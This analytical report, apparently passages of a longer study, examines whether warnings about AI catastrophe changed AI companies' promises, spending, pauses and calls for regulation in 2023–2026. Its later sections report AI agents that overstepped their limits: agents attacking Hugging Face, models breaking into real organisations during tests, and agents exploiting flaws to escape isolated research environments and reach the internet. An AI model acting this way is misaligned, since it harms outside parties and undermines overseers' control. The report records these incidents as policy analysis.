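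#### Changes at work

Some evidence about behaviour comes from long interviews that Vael Gates, one of the people behind the pilot, held with AI researchers in 2022. Gates presented them with arguments about the risks of advanced AI and contacted them again five or six months later. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it led them to do something new at work.

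If the percentage refers to everyone who replied, about 12 people acted. None of them had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. What researchers say right after hearing a warning may therefore poorly predict what they do later, which is a reason to distrust surveys that measure responses only within a few minutes of the warning.

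But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers reported their own behaviour to the person who had interviewed them. A "yes" could mean anything from reading a paper to changing jobs. An hour of conversation, in which a researcher can raise objections and hear replies, is also very different from a public warning.

A better study would record decisions about real products. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) describes interviews with 35 IBM developers who had built AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and mapped out how their team had tried to reduce one of them. Researchers could give half of such a group a warning of catastrophe, then check months later whether their teams had spent more time on safety or delayed a release. They could also ask what each team expected its competitors to do, to see whether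 engineers who were worried by the warning carried on anyway because they thought their rivals would.

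## What developers have promised and paid

Since 2023, the leaders of several AI companies have themselves warned that AI could cause human extinction. The effect of these warnings is hard to isolate because there is no way to observe the same years without them. The record shows what the companies promised afterwards, how much of that outsiders could confirm, and what the companies gave away.

### The extinction statement

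On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people working in AI signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign (IT Brew, 2023).

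The organisers wanted to create common knowledge, so that experts who privately worried about AI would learn how many others did too. That could help cooperation, since players in the 28-day Spanish experiment gave more once they learned that others approved of giving. But a signature expressed only a personal belief about what the world should do. It didn't commit a company to spend anything, and it gave rivals little reason to expect that the company would.

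### The White House commitments

Two months later companies began to make promises about their own conduct. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, which engineers call red-teaming
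- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made audio and images
- publish what their systems can and can't do
- study risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

In July the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. There was no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no system for checking compliance.

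Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and scored the 16 companies using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, the companies passed 53 per cent of the tests. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

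A failed test means that the team found no adequate public evidence, which is different from evidence that the company did nothing. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief. The average score there was about 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure fits the scores of the individual companies.)

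Companies did best on promises that it also suited them to keep. All 16 published what their models could do, which the market rewards anyway, as Wang and colleagues note. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. The high average score for labelling AI-made content, 92 per cent, is weak evidence against this pattern, since many companies passed those tests only because they don't make audio or images.

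These scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's usual practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. Meta's executives did not sign the extinction statement, but the company scored 67 per cent, close to the 73 per cent for Microsoft, whose chief technology officer signed it.

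### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure and manage severe risks. According to the UK government, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. A company that kept this second promise would lose ground to rivals while everyone shared the benefit, so the promise is much closer to cooperation than a signature or a grant is.

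Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The Seoul frameworks were due in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. More companies had signed by then, and more frameworks followed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research group that tests AI models, listed 12 published frameworks in December 2025. Six other signatories, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China (now Z.ai), had published nothing. IBM and Samsung had published documents that did not explain how they would manage severe risks from their most advanced models.

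Developers have published safety frameworks without committing to much in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

Developers could have scored higher without matching nuclear power, which may be an unfair standard for a young industry. A company that copied the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, an ordinary business practice that requires no new science.

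The wording also gives companies wide discretion. Most say that they "may consider" important steps, or will take them "as appropriate". Several measure their risks against those of competitors, so if every company became more reckless, each could still describe its own risk as acceptable. This is conditional cooperation, as in the experiments, because the promises explicitly depend on what other companies do.

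California's SB 53 now gives some of these promises legal backing. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to write ones that are hard to break.

### The 2026 safety index

The most recent independent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, gathered up to 3 June. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

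The table combines these grades with the White House scores from Wang and colleagues. "Existential safety" is the index's term for being prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The last column counts publications since 2023 that might help prevent large-scale harm from AI.

| Company | White House score | Safety framework | Overall grade | Existential safety | Safety publications |
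|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | C | D | 40 |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None | D- | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | None | D- | F | 4 |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None | F | F | 0 |
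| Mistral | Did not sign | None | F | F | 0 |

The index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C fits OpenAI's score of 2.28, because a C+ starts at 2.3.

Executives' public warnings are a poor predictor of their companies' results in the index. The chief executive of Z.ai signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, but his company had published neither a safety framework nor any research that met the index's definition. Elon Musk is one of the executives whose warnings Engagious tested on its focus groups, but his company, xAI, failed the index's assessment. Meta, whose executives did not sign the 2023 statement, ranked above both companies.

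The three companies whose leaders did sign that statement are at the top of the table. They are also among the richest and longest established, and have had more time to build safety teams, so their ranking is not clear evidence for the opposite conclusion. Even they got no better than a D+ for existential safety, the subject of the statement.

The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system starting to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

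The Future of Life Institute bases the index mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as bad practice. The institute is also a campaigning organisation, and two of the index's 37 indicators credit companies for answering its survey and for endorsing the statement on superintelligence. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either, though these two indicators can't explain much of the gap between the highest and lowest grades.

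### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The largest specific pledge came from OpenAI in July 2023, weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement. The company set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Computing power is a much more serious contribution than a signature, because chips used for safety research can't train or run a product at the same time.

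Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's quarterly budgets allotted it far less, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members.

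OpenAI's promise was vague from the start. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. The 20 per cent was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the team would have received only 2 per cent of the new total even under the most generous reading.

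OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In its defence, the four years had not run out, and the company could have put the computing power into other safety work. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a plan that relied more on testing models under development. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But Leike complained publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", and when OpenAI disbanded the team, it ended any chance that the team would receive the rest.

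### Money for outside research

Grants to independent researchers are easier to count, though still mostly self-reported. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute created for research on keeping AI under human control. OpenAI's chief financial officer had put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, a rate at which the company takes in $7.5 million in a little over three hours.

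The Future of Life Institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The institute took this figure from a third-party website, so it is less reliable than the OpenAI figure. The institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies.

Companies have also given money jointly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million that October, with some of the money coming from philanthropists. If the four companies had split the full cost of a $10 million fund equally, each would have paid $2.5 million.

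Fear of free-riding does not easily explain these sums, because a company can make a grant without waiting for others to do the same, and another few million dollars would not put a company of this size at a disadvantage. The company may have other reasons for giving so little, such as a shortage of good outside projects or a belief that its own researchers would use the money better. But the Turin students seemed to give more after the disaster video, whereas the companies have made big promises about joint restraint and given little.

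### Who benefits from the contributions

Because much safety work also improves a company's own product, the table sorts the main contributions by who can use the results.

| Contribution | Who can use the results | What companies report |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring their own models | Mainly the company and its customers | Most extensive at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Warnings exchanged through the Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members say they have shared information, without details |
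| Free use of models for safety researchers | Researchers the company approves | Usually $1,000 of credit at Anthropic, up to $1,000 at OpenAI |
| Grants to independent researchers | Anyone, once the work is published | $7.5 million from OpenAI |
| The companies' own published research | Anyone, including rivals | 127 publications from five companies |

Testing can still protect people outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, would have been better off if OpenAI had controlled its agents more tightly. But a company has commercial reasons to do much of this work anyway.

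The Forum's warnings fall somewhere in between. Its members have agreed to tell each other about flaws in their systems, attempts to steal or misuse their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Every member can use the same warning, but developers outside the Forum don't receive it. In February 2026 the Forum said that members had successfully shared such information, but it didn't say which companies had done so or what kinds of incidents were involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every member contributes or some mainly receive warnings.

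Free credits help researchers who have little money, but the company decides who gets them, and they cover only its own models. Anthropic also pays for and supervises four-month fellowships in safety research, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor participants in MATS, an outside training programme. These programmes produce research that others can read and let the companies get to know people they may want to hire.

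Published research is the clearest public good on the list, since a rival can use it without paying. The Future of Life Institute counted 20 publications from Anthropic in 2025, up from 7 in 2023, and 9 from Google DeepMind, down from 13. These counts give minor and major papers equal weight and leave out findings the companies didn't publish.

### Why companies warn and give

Critics have called the warnings marketing from the beginning. The Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the possibility in its headline on the day the extinction statement came out. A company that says its technology might end the world is also telling investors that the technology is extremely powerful, and the statement's signatories gave up nothing by signing it. The critics' best evidence is OpenAI's computing pledge. The company got publicity for announcing it, then refused requests for the computing power in private,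 which became known only because employees talked.

The usual reply to the claim that these warnings are advertising is that many people who signed them had nothing to sell. Hinton and Bengio signed as university professors, and AI companies' marketing would not explain why they were worried. Frightening the public is also a risky way to sell a product. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it wrote that it had no solution for "steering and controlling a potentially superintelligent AI", which is a reason for customers to hesitate and for legislators to act.

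A published account, relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, gives some evidence of what one executive said in private. Before he left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top item was a clause in the company's charter under which OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival close to building human-level AI and help it instead. Amodei then discovered that a deal with Microsoft would let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman does not remember the confrontation that followed.

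This is Amodei's own recollection, and it flatters him. If it is accurate, he was privately arguing for a form of cooperation that required sacrifice years before warnings of extinction became common in the industry. Resignations are stronger evidence, because people who left OpenAI could lose shares in the company if they criticised it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI, said he had lost trust that its leaders would handle human-level AI responsibly.

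The two sides are partly answering different questions. The reply to the critics shows that people who warn of catastrophe, including some inside the companies, often mean it, while the critics' evidence is about what the companies then did. An executive can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still refuse the safety team's request for chips because a product launch needs them.

Some critics think the warnings are meant to shape regulation, but they accuse companies of two nearly opposite things. One charge is regulatory capture, in which large companies seek rules that only they can afford to follow, to keep out smaller competitors. The rules described here would do this badly because a small start-up would escape them. The first White House commitments applied only to models beyond the existing frontier, and SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a framework.

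The other charge is that companies try to delay binding rules by talking about catastrophe and making voluntary promises. In April 2026 Fortune reported that critics considered OpenAI's policy proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so companies that didn't want regulation had a reason to make the commitments look sufficient. Experiments on environmental policy found that voluntary programmes can reduce demand for stricter rules in this way.

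The charge of delay fits the record better than the charge of capture, but it doesn't fit every company equally. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. It doesn't make that recommendation to Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, when the bill was about to make some of Anthropic's voluntary promises enforceable.

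## When developers slow down or ask to be regulated

In January 2026 Dario Amodei published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Four weeks later his company, Anthropic, dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. During the rest of the year several AI companies paused training, held back models and asked for laws. The year is therefore a useful case for studying whether developers behave as conditional cooperators.

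### The promise Anthropic gave up

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

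The company still plans to take some measures whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing safeguards against its models helping with biological weapons and publishing a risk report every three to six months. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, the company explains when it would delay a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

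| Situation | Condition in the policy | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Rivals are careful | "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
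| A rival has a better safeguard | "strong evidence" that it is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more | A "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is what people usually mean by a race. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both promises to delay require strong evidence about rivals, so the company can continue when it is uncertain. This is conditional cooperation with a strict condition, since one careless competitor is enough to cancel it.

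An Anthropic author who takes "significant responsibility" for the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The author writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments, but that it was to blame for giving the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start, and that moving to one now was a "massive" change. Both points matter to a rival deciding whether to slow down, because the old promise looked reliable but Anthropic could withdraw it when it became hard to keep.

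The new policy also applies when Anthropic judges that the industry is creating a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would create that risk anyway. In that case, Anthropic must report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. It could therefore issue more warnings when it decides not to slow down. Version 3.4, issued in July, kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

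### A warning in June and an attack in July

On 4 June two senior Anthropic employees, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, called for a global agreement to temporarily pause or slow the development of frontier models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They feared recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* notes that companies had no way to confirm that a rival had stopped, and that no organisation had the standing to call a pause. Anthropic's immediate plan was to hold discussions. Some experts were unconvinced, including Mark Riedl, a computing professor quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, who said that the big companies were jumping on a "hype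 train".

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code, the company wrote in August. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned training run remained on hold after that. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

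OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Besides the attack, OpenAI had another reason for caution, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking ability in its safety framework, which it was rewriting.

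Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Between these events, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan (2026) describes the signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex (2026), *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).

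The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for the ability to slow down later, a smaller request than asking their employers to slow down now. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

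### Offers and pledges in September

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to pace its development of AI. He said this means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

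His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check what the company does during training as well as the finished model. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

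Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Amodei wrote that the second step would need government support because the law makes some forms of coordination between companies difficult. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown would allow more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

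OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is the year's clearest example of one developer following another. But evaluators don't slow development by themselves. Their main drawback for a developer is that outsiders see confidential work, and after the July attack OpenAI had reasons to accept that regardless of what Anthropic did. Evaluators matter more for what they could make possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, revealing hidden progress makes it easier for firms to keep pacing.

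OpenAI stopped training again later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. At the end of September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The same was true of the White House commitments of 2023.

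### Whether the pauses and pledges lasted

OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During its security checks, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

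NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI barred internet access for frontier-model training. NDTV dates the original breach to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun on 20 September. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. So outsiders could examine at least part of the system, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI had given them the continuing access it had promised.

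Anthropic carried out its own pledge more visibly. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees can see most information except user data, legal material and model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can ask them to remove information in certain agreed categories.

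#### Faster progress at Anthropic

A separate METR project estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR thought that much of the increase came from using AI to build AI. Because METR studied data from mid-August to late October, most of the year's progress it measured came before Amodei's essay. We therefore can't use the estimate to tell whether the essay slowed Anthropic down.

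METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. This measure differs from the February policy's threshold for a "highly capable" model, although the two sound similar. METR compared test scores, whereas the threshold concerns what a model could bring about and uses 2018–2024 as the baseline for progress. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic's promise to delay would still depend on its lead or on its rivals' precautions.

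Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) identifies as the most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This makes pacing difficult, because rivals need to know how fast a developer is moving before they can trust it to slow down, but an explanation of its speed could help them overtake it.

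#### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had made a more direct sacrifice by postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment, and would wait longer if the results didn't satisfy it. It had also put new frontier releases on hold until it was better at detecting misuse.

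Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead. But the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so it had new products to sell while it delayed the next ones. Investors didn't visibly punish the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to CNBC figures in the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. However, one day's trading after a volatile first week on the stock market is weak evidence of the eventual cost.

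In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi is sceptical of Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. He replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

### What each step depended on

The table separates steps that a developer took regardless of its rivals from those that depended on rivals or governments.

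| Date in 2026 | Step | Depended on | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic limits its promise to pause | Rivals | None; it avoids a possible future cost |
| 4 June | Anthropic asks for a global pause or slowdown | Rivals and governments | None unless others agree |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training | Nobody else | Two weeks on some models, longer on its largest run |
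| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Government | A signature |
| By 31 August | Anthropic pauses some training and tests | Nobody else | Several weeks of that work |
| 9 September | OpenAI asks for mandatory rules | Government | None until a law passes |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit evaluators | Nobody else | Access to confidential work |
| Mid-September | OpenAI promises the same | Followed a rival's step | Similar access, if it keeps the promise |
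| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again | Nobody else | 11 days |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody else | Income from the planned release |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Joint pledge | Little, since nobody can enforce it |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | Nobody else | At least six weeks |

The steps that slowed development were all unilateral, even though fear of free-riding should discourage companies from slowing down alone. But most of the steps were short, and the companies had their own reasons to take them. A developer whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits and lost customers, and few customers would want a model that exceeds its instructions. These pauses are therefore better evidence that companies fix faults in their own work than that they contribute to a public good.

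No developer made the larger sacrifices, such as a long pause or a limit on the rate of progress, on its own. These stayed conditional on what rivals did or what the law required. It is hard to say how much rivals' behaviour mattered, because none of these records shows what a company would have done if the others had held back.

### Did the warnings cause any of it?

Developers made these decisions amid both warnings and accidents, but the timing suggests that the accidents mattered more. Anthropic's June appeal, a prominent warning issued before the Hugging Face attack, led to plans for discussions. The attack led OpenAI to stop some of its research immediately. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

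Framing also plays a small part in Amodei's own explanation. He had warned about AI for years without asking for a slowdown, and he wrote in September that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He said he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the July attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Both are new evidence about the danger, so if he is right about his own motives, a calm description of the same facts might have persuaded him just as well.

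To attribute a pause to warnings alone, we would need a company to make a sacrifice soon after a public warning that contained little new information. The company would also need to have had no recent incident of its own and to face no law about to require the pause. Internal records could help. Suppose they showed that a company had approved a launch date, its test results hadn't changed, and its managers postponed the launch after a colleague publicly resigned. That would be fairly good evidence that the warning had an effect, unless the managers had already been discussing a security flaw.

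Anthropic's November delay comes closest. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident triggered the delay, but the site is a weak source and its article is mainly a repost. Even if the statement is accurate, the delay followed months of incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. The company was also preparing for a new Congress in January, and *Страх от загуба на контрол* describes pressure on AI firms to respond to safety concerns. Any of these could have contributed, as could a decision that the next model wasn't ready.

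Warnings that had no visible effect in June may still have changed how people reacted to the attack in July. As Amodei noted, the attack was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But people who had heard about loss of control for years had a reason to treat it as more than a software fault. The employees' letter, published a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, may have drawn on that concern. We can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the attack using a single year's history.

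Public pressure is another possible route, since most Americans told pollsters in the weeks after the September warnings that they wanted AI to slow down. But the first pauses began in the summer, so they can't have been a response to those warnings or polls.

### Developers that saw no need for a common slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, did not join September's calls. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Two weeks later Meta signed the White House accord.

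His position is defensible. Companies that find problems in their own tests and delay models until they have fixed them may not need to wait for each other. This works less well when a disaster would mostly harm people outside the company, or when a delay would lose so much business that managers accept the risk.

Google's position was less clear. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's proposal, but according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases may be consistent with his support, since pacing in Amodei's sense allows them, and Amodei was also still releasing models in November. But this means a company can support the idea while changing very little.

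Other critics thought the proposal asked for far too little. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

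### Do common rules protect the leaders?

In his second essay, Amodei asks for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds for further progress. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, sees this as regulatory capture and asks who would oversee the officials with the power to block a model.

A common speed limit might protect the leading company even if compliance cost nothing, because that company would keep its lead while every company waited. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

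Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, makes the harsher charge that the outside auditors would come from a network with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The February policy partly guards against this by barring reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company and individual reviewers from having close personal relationships with its staff. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although developers give it free use of their models. But Anthropic still selects its own reviewers, so having a public agency choose them would answer the objection better.

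The main reply to the critics is that only common rules remove the penalty for slowing down first. Anthropic's own waiting periods suggest how much that penalty matters. According to Freedom Bunker, the company now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help build future models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic accepts alone. A company willing to slow down if its rivals did too would make this kind of offer, though Amodei may be asking for more than he expects to get, and a company can also favour a long delay because it is ahead.

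The critics and Amodei can both be right, because a rule that stops a careful leader from losing ground also stops its rivals from gaining it. But that could change depending on which models have to wait. If the wait applied only to models that advanced the industry's frontier, a company that caught up with the leader could use its new model immediately while the leader waited. If it applied to each company's best model, followers would have to wait too, and the leader's position would be safer.
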